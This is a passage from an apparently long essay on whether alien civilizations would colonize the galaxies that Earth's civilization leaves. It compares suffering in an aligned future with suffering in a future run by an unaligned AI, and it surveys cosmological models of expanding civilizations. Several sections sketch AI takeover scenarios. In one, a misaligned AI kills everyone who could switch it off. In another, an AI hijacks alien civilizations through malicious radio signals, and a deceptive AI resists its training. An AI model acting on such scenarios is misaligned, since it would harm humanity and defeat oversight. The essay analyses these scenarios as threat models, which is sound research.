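If the shares are equal, the last term is zero. If the AI would claim less than the aligned civilization, the unaligned future is worse by *u* − *h* in the galaxies that both would claim, as before, and by *s* × *a* − *h* in those that only the aligned civilization would claim. The second amount differs because any colonists of those galaxies in the unaligned future would come from other civilizations.

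For example, let *h* be 0.5 and let *u* and *a* be 1, and suppose an aligned civilization would claim everything and an unaligned AI only a fifth. If the rest stays empty, the AI's future contains 0.2 units of suffering and the aligned future 0.5, so someone who only wanted to minimize suffering would have to prefer the AI. If others would take 64% of what the AI leaves, they add 0.8 × 0.64 × 1, or about 0.51, which brings the AI's future to about 0.71, more than the aligned future's 0.5.

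With these densities, the AI's future no longer contains less suffering than the aligned one once *s* reaches 0.375. The true share is probably higher than that if Finnveden's model is roughly right, and higher still if Riché is. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), an earlier post in Riché's series, puts it at 84%, at least for people who count their decisions as also deciding for their exact copies. That would bring suffering in the AI's future to 0.87. But the result also depends on how much suffering the other civilizations cause. If they cause only 0.5 units, like the humans, a share of 64% brings the AI's future to 0.46, still slightly below the aligned one.

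Here are the same densities with other shares:

| | *e_h* | *e_u* | Aligned and unaligned, if nobody else comes | Aligned and unaligned, if *s* = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim everything | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| The AI claims a fifth | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.71 |
| The AI never expands | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.64 |
| The aligned civilization is slower | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 and 1 | 0.53 and 1 |
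| The aligned civilization stays at home | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.64 and 1 |

On the empty-space baseline, the unaligned future has less suffering only if *e_u* × *u* is less than *e_h* × *h*. For that to hold, an unaligned AI that causes twice as much suffering per galaxy as an aligned civilization would have to claim less than half as many galaxies, and one that causes ten times as much would have to claim less than a tenth as many. So people who expect rare, terrible outcomes to make *u* very large will usually rank the two futures in the same order on either baseline. Replacement changes the order mainly for people who think unaligned AI is only moderately worse than humans and quite likely to stay near Earth.

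### AI catastrophes that leave space open

*e_u* is an expected share, so it will be low if an unaligned AI often destroys humanity and then doesn't colonize space. Riché's model in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming...* (2025), another post in the series, assumes that a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of becoming a spacefaring civilization and an aligned one a 100% chance. If we read these chances as shares and use the densities above, the two futures tie at 0.5 on the empty-space baseline. With *s* at 0.64, the unaligned future rises to 0.82.

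The 50% is an assumption, but Riché gives several reasons why the chance might be well below one:

- It is easier to destroy humanity than to destroy humanity and survive. An AI might be able to do the intellectual work needed to kill everyone before machines can do the manual work needed to keep its own hardware running.
- AIs might fight each other on a timescale of milliseconds. If their abilities depend on having time to think, they could be much less capable in such a conflict than they are against humans.
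- People will probably train at least some early AIs to be humble, to have little impact, or to care little about the distant future or their own survival. Riché concedes that a misaligned AI, especially a deceptive one, might not fully absorb this training.

The first seems the strongest to me-independent of any view about what AIs want, because it depends only on which abilities come first.

 

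Tomasik, however, finds it hard to see how a paperclip maximizer without general intelligence could cause human extinction. He would class it with other catastrophes that are deadly and destabilizing but leave survivors. If he is right, the AIs that matter here must be intelligent enough to kill everyone but still unable or unwilling to leave Earth. Riché's first point suggests that such AIs are possible, but they might exist only briefly before more capable ones arrive.

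The astronomer Michael Garrett has proposed that advanced AI might limit the lifetime of any technological civilization, an idea that Centauri Dreams discusses as a possible explanation of why we see no aliens. If AI did this without going on to colonize space, *e_u* would be close to zero. But the same thing would happen to aliens, so fewer of them would expand and *s* would be lower too. Reasons for expecting a low *e_u* that apply only to Earth, such as how people here train their AIs, don't lower *s*.

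People could also try to lower *e_u* deliberately. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, which humans could remove later if the systems proved to accept correction. If this worked, a failure of alignment would bring *s* × *a* of suffering (0.64 in the example) instead of *u* (1).

This is an improvement only if *u* is greater than *s* × *a*, and views that count happiness can differ here from those that don't. Riché's model counts both happiness and suffering, assigns zero value to a misaligned AI's future, and assumes that alien civilizations would create something good on average. Under those assumptions, an AI that filled space with machinery incapable of experience would be a disaster, because it would keep the aliens out. For someone who counts only suffering, the same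 AI would be the best colonist available, because its *u* would be zero and it would prevent all the suffering that the aliens would have caused in those galaxies.

### How likely an unaligned AI is to expand

*Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a rogue AI, unlike a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster, would probably keep aliens out of Earth and the surrounding regions. One respondent agreed for the classic scenario, in which a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then expands to get resources, though they saw a small chance that aliens would defeat the AI or trade with it. But they thought many other AI catastrophes were quite compatible with alien colonization, and they doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident about any feature of the world after a catastrophe caused by a technology that doesn't exist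 yet.

The questioner answered that an agent able to take over the world single-handedly could presumably colonize some galaxies as well. That is plausible for an agent that wins by outthinking everyone, but less so for one that only releases a pathogen. Another commenter guessed that notably fewer AIs would conquer space than would end human civilization. They also noted that we see no sign of an AI colonizing space, and took this as minor evidence that we might not create one that does. However, we see no sign of aligned civilizations colonizing space either, so this is little evidence about the difference between *e_u* and *e_h*.

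The main argument for expecting expansion is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources and power, because these are useful for almost any goal. An agent with 100,000 galaxies could do more of almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the effects of a rogue superintelligence would very likely extend beyond Earth (*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They consider the specific technologies in their story speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits.

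In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents won't necessarily pursue something by any means just because it is useful for many goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't show this.

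As an objection to AI takeover, this mostly lowers *q*. It has less force against expansion after a takeover. An AI that has already disempowered humanity has shown that it will go to extreme lengths for at least some of its goals, and colonizing empty galaxies requires overriding far fewer scruples than getting rid of people does. The objection keeps some force because an AI might go to extreme lengths for a local goal. An AI that wanted permanent control of one data centre might kill everyone who could switch it off and have little reason to colonize other galaxies, though even this AI might want to monitor nearby civilizations.

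In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues more formally for a similar conclusion. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that had just taken over Earth, with no aliens nearby, would fit that description unusually well.

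*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the idea of an AI with one overriding goal, on the grounds that AIs trained on human texts absorb many different values and that an intelligent agent needs this variety to stay flexible. Such variety makes a paperclip maximizer less likely, but it may not make expansion less likely. An AI with 50 goals has a reason to expand if even one of them benefits from more galaxies, unless another is to leave those galaxies alone.

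An unaligned AI that survives its own takeover therefore seems likely, but not certain, to expand. If we take 90% as the upper limit on that probability and assume that any AI that expands claims everything, *e_u* is 0.9. The unaligned future in the example then contains 0.9 units of suffering if nobody else comes and 0.96 if *s* is 0.64, so the simple result that aliens cancel out is nearly right. At Riché's 50%, replacement adds 0.32 units. Much of the disagreement about whether aliens matter to this comparison is about where *e_u* lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

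### Slower and faster expansion

If both kinds of colonist expand, they may do so at different speeds. An aligned civilization might deliberate for a long time before sending probes, or send them more cautiously. In the table's fourth row, it claims only 80% of what the AI would. Counting aliens then reduces the extra suffering in the unaligned future from 0.6 to about 0.47, because aliens cause some suffering in the galaxies that the aligned civilization misses.

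An unaligned AI might also have faster ways to spread. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* describes Alexey Turchin's idea that an AI could use radio telescopes to send malicious signals to alien civilizations. The signals would travel at the speed of light, and a civilization that ran the code in them would be taken over by a copy of Earth's AI.

The formula doesn't cover this case properly, because it assumes that others would have taken only a fraction *s* of the extra galaxies. Here the AI takes them from civilizations that already hold them, so each captured galaxy adds *u* − *a* of suffering. If the AI causes as much suffering per galaxy as the civilizations it replaces, the total stays the same, and if it causes less, the total falls. The first-arrival rule also fails, since the aliens were there first.

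### Holding back on moral grounds

An aligned civilization might decide that colonizing space would be wrong. This possibility supports an argument for preserving humanity even if one fears what it would do in space. The argument is that survivors will know more than we do and can still choose not to go, a choice that extinction would permanently remove.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the argument has some force, but not much. To hold back for good reasons, future people would need to have good enough values, understand well enough what colonization would be like, resist strong economic incentives, and coordinate so well that no group set off on its own. People who managed all this would probably have colonized space fairly humanely anyway. Indifferent or malicious agents, who account for most of the expected harm, wouldn't stop. In a rough model where the value of the future has a 90% chance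 of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz found that the option to hold back was worth only 0.07. Tomasik is also doubtful, because he expects that most people who discovered a huge new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

Both objections are about whether future people would make the right choice. Replacement is a further problem because it makes even the right choice achieve less. The 0.07 comes from the part of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay that assumes an empty universe, in which holding back prevents all the harm of colonization. If other civilizations would colonize the same space, holding back reduces harm by only *h* − *s* × *a*, and it increases harm if *h* is smaller than *s* × *a*.

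Suppose that *h* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, that survivors will find out which, and that they want to minimize suffering. On the empty-space baseline, they stay at home in both cases, which prevents 0.5 units of suffering on average. If *s* × *a* is 0.64, they should stay at home only when *h* is 0.8, which prevents 0.16 units. That case has a 50% chance, so the option to stay at home prevents 0.08 units on average, less than a sixth as much as on the empty-space baseline.

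However, the option to go ahead with colonization becomes more valuable. If humanity died out, others would cause 0.64 units of suffering in either case. Survivors who chose correctly would cause only 0.2 when *h* is low, which makes their survival worth 0.22 units on average. Their survival would be worth nothing on the empty-space baseline, because extinction and staying at home would both lead to no suffering. So a suffering-focused person who trusts future people to choose well still has a reason to want them to survive, but the reason is now that they might colonize space humanely before someone else does it badly.

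For people who count happiness as well as suffering, replacement can strengthen the case for not colonizing space. If humans would make space a bad place and aliens would make it a good one, staying home avoids the harm and lets the aliens settle the galaxies instead.

If compassionate civilizations are the most likely to hold back from colonizing, the galaxies they leave will tend to go to less scrupulous ones. Estimates of *a* should therefore describe the civilizations that actually expand, which may be worse than the average civilization capable of expanding. The same selection could happen on Earth if most people decided to stay and a few left anyway.

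Under the first-arrival rule, a civilization that objected to filling space with minds could also claim the galaxies and leave them mostly unused, with just enough machinery to keep others out. *e_h* would then be 1 and *h* would be close to zero, as long as the machinery couldn't suffer. A classical utilitarian would consider this a great waste, but someone who wants to minimize suffering would prefer it to staying at home whenever another civilization might colonize those galaxies.

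## How models of expanding civilizations divide up space

The replacement share *s* depends on how common other expanding civilizations are, when they set out and how fast they travel. Nobody knows how common they are, but if we assume some density, we can work out which galaxies colonists from Earth would reach first, and which of those another civilization would reach later if Earth sent no colonists. The models below all do some version of this, and they differ much more on the density than on what follows from it.

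### How far colonists can travel

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, most galaxies are already out of reach. Even at the speed of light, probes leaving Earth now could reach only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe (the region whose light has had time to reach us).

Modellers usually measure distances between galaxies in *comoving* coordinates, which stretch along with space, so that a galaxy keeps roughly the same position. If *a*(*t*) is the factor by which space has stretched by time *t*, a civilization whose frontier moves past nearby galaxies at speed *v* covers a comoving distance equal to the integral of *v*/*a*(*t*) over time. Because *a* keeps growing, the frontier covers less comoving distance each year and eventually makes almost no progress. The volume reached is proportional to the cube of the speed, so colonists travelling at 80% of light speed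 reach about half the volume they would at light speed.

Finnveden calculated that a civilization that set out 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times as much volume as one leaving Earth today. One that sets out 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% as much as one leaving today. About 100 billion years from now, nobody will be able to leave their own group of galaxies, which for us is the Local Group, with a little over 50 galaxies.

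Finnveden took the figure of 80% of light speed from a 2013 study of intergalactic travel by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. A probe that coasted would slow down relative to the galaxies around it, reaching 56% of light speed after 10 billion years. To keep up its speed, it could stop at galaxies along the way to gather energy and accelerate again, and Finnveden assumes that it does so every 300 million years. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) compares the frontier of a civilization to a plane rather than a thrown ball, because a plane's engines maintain its speed relative to the air around it.

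### Finnveden's simulation

Finnveden's simulation works as follows:

1. *Planets form.* Star formation peaked a few billion years after the Big Bang and has declined since. Earth-like planets need heavy elements that earlier stars had to make first, so their formation peaks about 2 billion years later.
2. *Some planets produce civilizations.* A small, fixed fraction of these planets gives rise to a civilization that spreads between galaxies. This happens about 4.55 billion years after the planet forms, as on Earth, with a standard deviation of a billion years. The fraction sets the density of civilizations, and Finnveden repeats the simulation for many values of it.
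3. *Points stand in for galaxies.* The simulated region is large enough to include any civilization whose probes could ever meet probes from Earth. It holds about 400 billion galaxies, which is too many to track, so Finnveden scatters 100,000 points at random and lets each represent about 4 million galaxies.
4. *Civilizations spread.* The simulation runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, when few new planets are forming. At each step, any unclaimed point may produce a civilization, which then expands in all directions at 80% of light speed. The program records the earliest time at which anyone reaches each point.
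5. *Nobody has reached Earth yet.* If a simulated civilization would have arrived here before today, the program carries on as if it had never arisen.
6. *Earth's arrival times come last.* Finnveden works out when probes leaving Earth now would reach each point, and compares this with the recorded time. Under the first-arrival rule, Earth gets the points that its probes reach first.

The simulated civilizations spread as if nobody ever left Earth, so a second run without Earth is unnecessary. The recorded times already show which of Earth's galaxies others would take and which would stay empty.

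At the median density, after adjusting for the fact that we exist, probes from Earth arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach. Other civilizations would eventually take nearly all of that 0.5%, so *s* is close to 1. Earth's share is so small because the Sun formed fairly late compared with most stars, and many civilizations have a head start.

If civilizations are rarer, Earth's civilization gets more space, but others would take a smaller fraction of that space in its absence. S. Jay Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) introduced the comparison between expanding civilizations and phase transitions. Civilizations fill space rather like bubbles of steam in boiling water, starting at random places and growing until they run into each other. Suppose that, on average, *N* civilizations arise close enough and early enough to reach a particular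 galaxy by some date. Under a formula from the physics of phase transitions, the chance that none has reached it by then is *e*^(−*N*), which is higher when civilizations are rarer.

Suppose, for illustration, that the expected number of civilizations able to reach a galaxy before Earth does equals the expected number able to reach it only afterwards.

| Expected number before Earth, and again after | Chance that Earth is first | Chance that others would come later, if Earth would have been first | Chance that the galaxy stays empty without Earth |
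|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99% | less than 0.01% |

The bottom row is similar to Finnveden's result at the median density. In the top row, Earth gets almost everything, and most of it would otherwise have stayed empty, so such universes count heavily when *s* is averaged over resources.

Replacement should also be more likely in galaxies near Earth, such as those in Laniakea, than in galaxies near the edge of the reachable universe. If Earth's probes would reach a galaxy within 100 million years, other civilizations would have many billions of years in which to arrive later. But almost no civilization could arrive after Earth's probes at a galaxy that takes them 50 billion years to reach. A single value of *s* doesn't capture this difference.

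The assumed travel speed has little effect on how civilizations divide up space. If civilizations travel twice as fast, eight times as many planets could have sent colonists here by now, and none did. We should therefore estimate that expanding civilizations are about an eighth as common. But each can cover eight times as much space, so they divide it up in the same way. This argument assumes that probes maintain their speed. If they coast after leaving at 80% of light speed, Finnveden's average for *s* falls from 64% to 51%.

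Timing matters more. The average is 60% if civilizations take between 2 and 4.55 billion years to appear on a planet, and 73% if they take between 4.55 and 8 billion years. Combining fast evolution with early planet formation gives 49%, and combining slow evolution with late planet formation gives 81%. Earlier timing lowers the average because if most civilizations should have appeared long ago, the empty sky is strong evidence that they are rare, whereas if most are only appearing about now, there could be many that haven't had time to reach us.

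### Hard steps and humanity's early date

Finnveden's simulation takes the density as an input, while Hanson and colleagues try to infer it, partly from how early in the universe's history humanity appeared.

Their argument uses the *hard-steps model*, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an evolutionary transition that is necessary for intelligent life but would typically take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the origin of complex cells are popular candidates. Only a tiny, lucky fraction of planets get through all the steps.

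In any given million years, a planet has a tiny and roughly constant chance of completing its next hard step. The chance of completing one such step within time *t* is therefore proportional to *t*, and the chance of completing *n* of them in sequence is proportional to *t*^*n*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is about a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Biologists use the same model for cancer, which usually requires a single cell to acquire six or seven unlikely mutations.

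On the lucky planets, the steps are spread out about evenly, even if some are much harder than others. If a planet has a window of length *T* and *n* steps, the average gap between steps is *T*/(*n* + 1), and so is the average time left over at the end. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate *n* from Earth's history. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. They use six as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

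About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars can support advanced life, the power law makes it far more likely to appear there, and nearly all civilizations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humanity in about the earliest tenth of advanced life.

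They explain this with a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, nobody can evolve in an empty region after that, so everyone who finds themselves in one must be early. Similarly, if a campsite fills up by noon, everyone who gets a pitch must have arrived in the morning, even if most people would have preferred the afternoon.

The resulting model has only three parameters: the power in the power law, the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate the rate by assuming that humanity's date is a typical one for such a civilization to begin. They infer the speed from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. If civilizations expanded slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we would probably see huge regions that they had altered. Civilizations expanding almost as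 fast as light would overrun us soon after we could first see them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each would eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and colonists from Earth would meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The earliest civilizations tend to get the largest territories, and later ones fill the gaps between them.

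In this model, other civilizations eventually take everything that Earth leaves, so *s* is 1. This is partly because Hanson and colleagues approximate the expansion of the universe by a power law, under which no galaxy becomes permanently unreachable. The approximation probably matters little if neighbouring civilizations are only a billion years or so away, but it would make *s* much too high if they were far apart.

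Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk did not reproduce Hanson and colleagues' conclusion that expanding civilizations exist. Cook suspects that they estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but argue that humanity is early by comparing it with all advanced life, including life on planets that last far longer.

The puzzle of why humanity is so early weakens if we consistently compare it with either civilizations on short-lived planets or civilizations on all planets. Humanity isn't particularly early among civilizations on short-lived planets, because star formation is coming to an end and nearly all of them will appear within about 50 billion years. If we instead count civilizations on all planets, our being on a short-lived one would be very strange if there were many hard steps and long-lived planets were habitable.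 Our location is therefore evidence that one of those two assumptions is false, and humanity looks early only if both are true.

Cook's objection seems strong to the extent that we are unsure whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support advanced life. These planets must orbit close to their star to stay warm, which exposes them to flares and tends to leave one side permanently facing the star. If astronomers became confident that such planets were habitable anyway, Cook's calculation would also favour a universe with many expanding civilizations.

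### Olson's estimates

Olson used the date of humanity's appearance before Hanson and colleagues did, but to answer a narrower question. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion*, Olson (2015) assumes that expanding civilizations exist and asks how common they can be if humanity's date of appearance isn't too unusual among civilizations that evolve in unclaimed galaxies.

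In Olson's model, civilizations appear between 4.5 and 6 billion years after their planets form, with no hard-steps power law, so long-lived planets don't have the special role they have for Hanson and colleagues. Without any expansion, the average civilization would appear when the universe was between 14.9 and 17.1 billion years old, depending on how often catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts set back evolution. Humanity appeared at 13.75 billion years, which is slightly early but unsurprising, so in this model our timing gives no reason to think that expanding civilizations exist.

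There is a limit to how common expanding civilizations can be. If they were very common, they would have filled the universe long ago, and we would be extremely late for a civilization that evolved in an empty galaxy. Olson modeled 81 scenarios, combining nine expansion speeds, three histories of catastrophes and three assumptions about how late humanity is. The table shows the results for expansion at 80% of light speed, with catastrophes following the observed rate of gamma-ray bursts. The last column scales the rate up to the observable universe, whose volume is about 420,000 cubic billion light-years.

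| Humanity's date | New expanding civilizations per cubic billion light-years, per billion years | Per observable universe, per billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00011 | about 50 |
| One standard deviation late | 0.00099 | about 400 |
| Two standard deviations late | 0.0035 | about 1,500 |

Speed affects these rates much more than it affects Finnveden's shares. If we treat our date as average, the rate is 0.055 at 10% of light speed and 0.000075 at 90%, a more than 700-fold difference. The rate again falls with the cube of the speed, because faster civilizations need fewer starting points to fill the same space.

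At all of these rates, expanding civilizations are extremely rare by everyday standards. Olson describes a typical rate as one new civilization every billion years in a region containing perhaps a hundred million large galaxies, which is still enough for them to take much of the universe.

The estimates also assume that all expanding civilizations behave alike. Olson warns that a mixture of rare fast expanders and common slow ones could substantially change the conclusions. It would also complicate replacement, because the first civilization to claim a galaxy might be a slow one that started nearby or a fast one from much further away.

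### Cook's two sample worlds

Cook's model combines the hard steps with Olson's formula for how space fills up. It also varies how long planets stay habitable, when the universe became suitable for life, how fast civilizations travel and what fraction of them expand. Cook describes two of the resulting worlds in detail, as examples rather than forecasts. Cook chose the crowded one because it makes our observations especially likely, and the sparse one because a total utilitarian might act as if we live in it, since decisions here would affect so much of it.

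| | Crowded world | Sparse world |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5 | 8 |
| Civilizations like ours that go on to expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expanding civilizations per observable universe | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Earth's share of its future light cone | 0.1% | 31% |
| Expanding civilizations larger than Earth's | 62% | about 20% |
| Median wait until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

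Earth's *future light cone* here means everything it could reach at the speed of light, which is about 4.5% of the observable universe. About 315 expanding civilizations start inside it in the crowded world and about seven in the sparse one. In the crowded world, an equal share of the light cone would be about 0.3%, but Earth gets only 0.1% because it starts later than many of the others. In the sparse world, an equal share would be about 14%, but Earth gets 31% because it is one of the earlier civilizations. Expanding at 85% of light speed, it could have claimed a little over 60% if there were no other civilizations, so others reach about half of its potential territory first.

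Cook thinks even 0.1% would almost certainly include all of Laniakea. In the crowded world, other civilizations will certainly be visible from Earth within about 4 billion years, and their colonists would arrive not long after their light. If Earth doesn't colonize Laniakea, another civilization will do so fairly soon by cosmic standards. In the sparse world, Laniakea could easily stay empty for 20 billion years, and by then the expansion of space will have made it much harder to reach.

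In another of Cook's examples, there are about 380 expanding civilizations per observable universe, all travelling at light speed. Earth gets 24% of its future light cone, and only about 6% of civilizations get more. Earth does nearly as well as in the sparse world, despite having more than twice as many competitors, because it expands faster than it did there and starts relatively early.

For most combinations of the number of hard steps and their difficulty, Cook finds that expanding civilizations eventually fill either almost none of the universe or all of it. This is because the difficulties multiply, so with six hard steps, making each one twice as hard cuts the number of civilizations by a factor of 64, which is more than the difference between Cook's two worlds. A middling estimate of *s* may therefore reflect uncertainty about whether the universe will be nearly empty or completely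 full, rather than a belief that others will take about half of it.

### Newer evidence on how common civilizations are

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the hard-steps model most directly in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that intelligent life took so long to appear because Earth's surface wasn't yet suitable for it.

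Much of the case for hard steps is that certain transitions seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give several other reasons why a transition might look unique:

- *The evidence has disappeared.* Most plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic machinery from a single ancient event, in which a cell took in a bacterium. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar machinery independently about 100 million years ago, and biologists know of only three species that have it. If they had evolved and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know.
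- *The winner took the niche.* The first organisms to make oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve the same ability.
- *The winner changed the planet.* Life itself filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions under which life had first appeared.

They explain the timing mainly by oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for about the first half of Earth's history, which ruled out complex cells and animals. Oxygen settled at levels suitable for humans only about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived here for only about the last 9% of that history. Open fires need even more oxygen than people do, and an industrial civilization presumably needs fires.

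Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires that the environmental changes were also likely, and they accept that this is unknown. Oxygen might build up more slowly on other planets, or never. If that is what usually happens, the improbable step is geological rather than biological, and civilizations could be just as rare as under the hard-steps model.

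If they are right, civilizations like ours are more common, because a planet with suitable chemistry doesn't need a series of lucky accidents to produce one. But the argument from humanity's early date becomes much weaker. Civilizations would tend to appear a few billion years after their planets became suitable, without the steep power law that favours planets lasting trillions of years, so there would be less need for a deadline to explain why we are here now.

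Even if evolution is easy, the number of *expanding* civilizations might not rise much, because none has reached us, which limits how many could have arisen nearby. If civilizations are common, we have to suppose that a smaller share of them expand. Finnveden's results would therefore change little, since the simulation already has civilizations appear about as long after their planet forms as ours did, with no hard steps in the timing. The clearest effect would be that the estimates by Hanson and colleagues lose much of their support.

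*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses this alternative but focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks. These are close to Carter's two original candidates, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. If these were the only hard steps, a planet habitable for ten times as long would have 100 times the chance of producing a civilization, not a million times, and the date of humanity's appearance would look less surprising. The number of steps determines how strongly that chance depends on how long a planet is habitable, but even two steps could be so improbable that life never gets through them anywhere else.

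The estimates also depend on whether we would notice expanding civilizations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that Hanson and colleagues assume such civilizations are highly visible, and argues that the empty sky doesn't rule out a quiet expansion by machines. It accepts that the parameters of Hanson and colleagues' model still constrain how densely such civilizations are spread. A quiet expansion would mainly mean that we can no longer infer a high speed from seeing nothing. Civilizations could then be slower and more numerous than Hanson and colleagues think, as long as they haven't arrived here.

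If quiet machines had already arrived, the first-arrival rule would give a different answer, because the galaxies humans hope to claim might already belong to another civilization. But a few hidden probes that left the stars alone wouldn't count as an expanding civilization in the relevant sense unless they kept others out.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026) examines the lower limit on the density of civilizations. The Drake equation estimates the number of communicating civilizations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of planets where life appears and how long a civilization sends out signals. Some published estimates are so low that we should expect far less than one civilization in the entire observable universe.

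Baak and Snoek argue that our own existence counts against such estimates. If the expected number of civilizations is *N*, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*N*). This chance is below 5% when *N* is less than 0.051, so they reject lower values with 95% confidence. They then apply this limit to their reconstruction of the wide range of possibilities that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord considered in 2018. The share of possibilities with an expected number below one falls from 26% to 2.4%.

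This depends on a disputed premise. Carter held that we can't infer how likely life is from our own existence, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had appeared. Baak and Snoek follow the physicist Daniel Whitmire in replying that we should judge a theory by how probable life on Earth would have been, under that theory, before life appeared. Similarly, someone who learns that a coin has landed heads many times in a row should suspect that it has two heads, even though the tosses have already happened. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning applies to our own existence.

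Even if it does, the limit is too low to tell us much about replacement. An average of 0.051 civilizations per observable universe is about 3,000 times lower than the density in Cook's sparse world. Baak and Snoek also calculate that, if the expected number is one, there is a 42% chance that at least one other civilization exists. But any particular civilization would have only about a 4.5% chance of having started inside Earth's future light cone, although one from outside could still take galaxies near the edge. For an average of one to start inside the light cone, there would have to be about 22 per observable universe, all of them expanding.

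The comparison is rough because the Drake equation counts civilizations sending signals at the same time, while replacement depends on all those that ever expand, including ones that don't exist yet. Baak and Snoek also don't account for our failure to detect anyone, which would rule out many of the highest densities. Their result makes it harder to believe that life is so improbable that we are alone in the observable universe. It doesn't settle whether the nearest expanding civilization will reach Laniakea in 2 billion years or never.

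## How much weight to give to crowded universes

An estimate of *s* has to average over many possible universes, from nearly empty to completely full. The result depends heavily on what we may infer from the fact that we exist. If life is common, the universe contains more civilizations like ours. Some people take this as a reason to believe that we live in a crowded universe, or to act as if we do, and others do not. In Finnveden's model, this choice alone moves *s* from about 1% to 64%.

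### An estimate that draws nothing from our existence

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, draw no special conclusion from our existence. They criticize the usual way of applying the Drake equation, which is to multiply together a single best guess for each factor. They give an invented example with nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. With the best guess of 0.1 for each, a star has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilization, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100, and the chance that it is empty is less than 1 in 10^43. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, about 21% of the galaxies turn out empty, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

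"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a range of values for each factor in the Drake equation. The average number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way comes out at 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. The paper estimates a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Our failure to detect anyone raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. Finding no signals from nearby stars barely changes the estimates. The highest figures come from assuming that a civilization elsewhere in the galaxy would probably have settled our neighbourhood by now.

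The 38% depends on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets where life appears. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life starts a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If life appeared on every habitable planet and every other factor took the lowest value they allow, the observable universe would still contain about 100,000 civilizations. We can therefore be alone in it only if life appears on fewer than one habitable planet in 100,000. Anyone confident that life starts more easily than that can reject their conclusion, but such confidence is hard to justify because nobody knows how life began.

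A substantial chance that Earth's civilization is alone lowers *s* by more than one might expect, because that civilization could colonize far more galaxies in an empty universe than in a crowded one.

### Three rules and two universes

An example with two possible universes shows what changes when we take our existence into account. In the sparse universe, exactly one civilization is in our situation, with no others in sight. It could claim 100 galaxies, all of which would otherwise stay empty. In the crowded universe, 100 civilizations are in our situation, so far apart that they never meet. Each could claim 5 galaxies, but other civilizations would take all 5 if it didn't. The two universes are equally likely before we take our existence into account.

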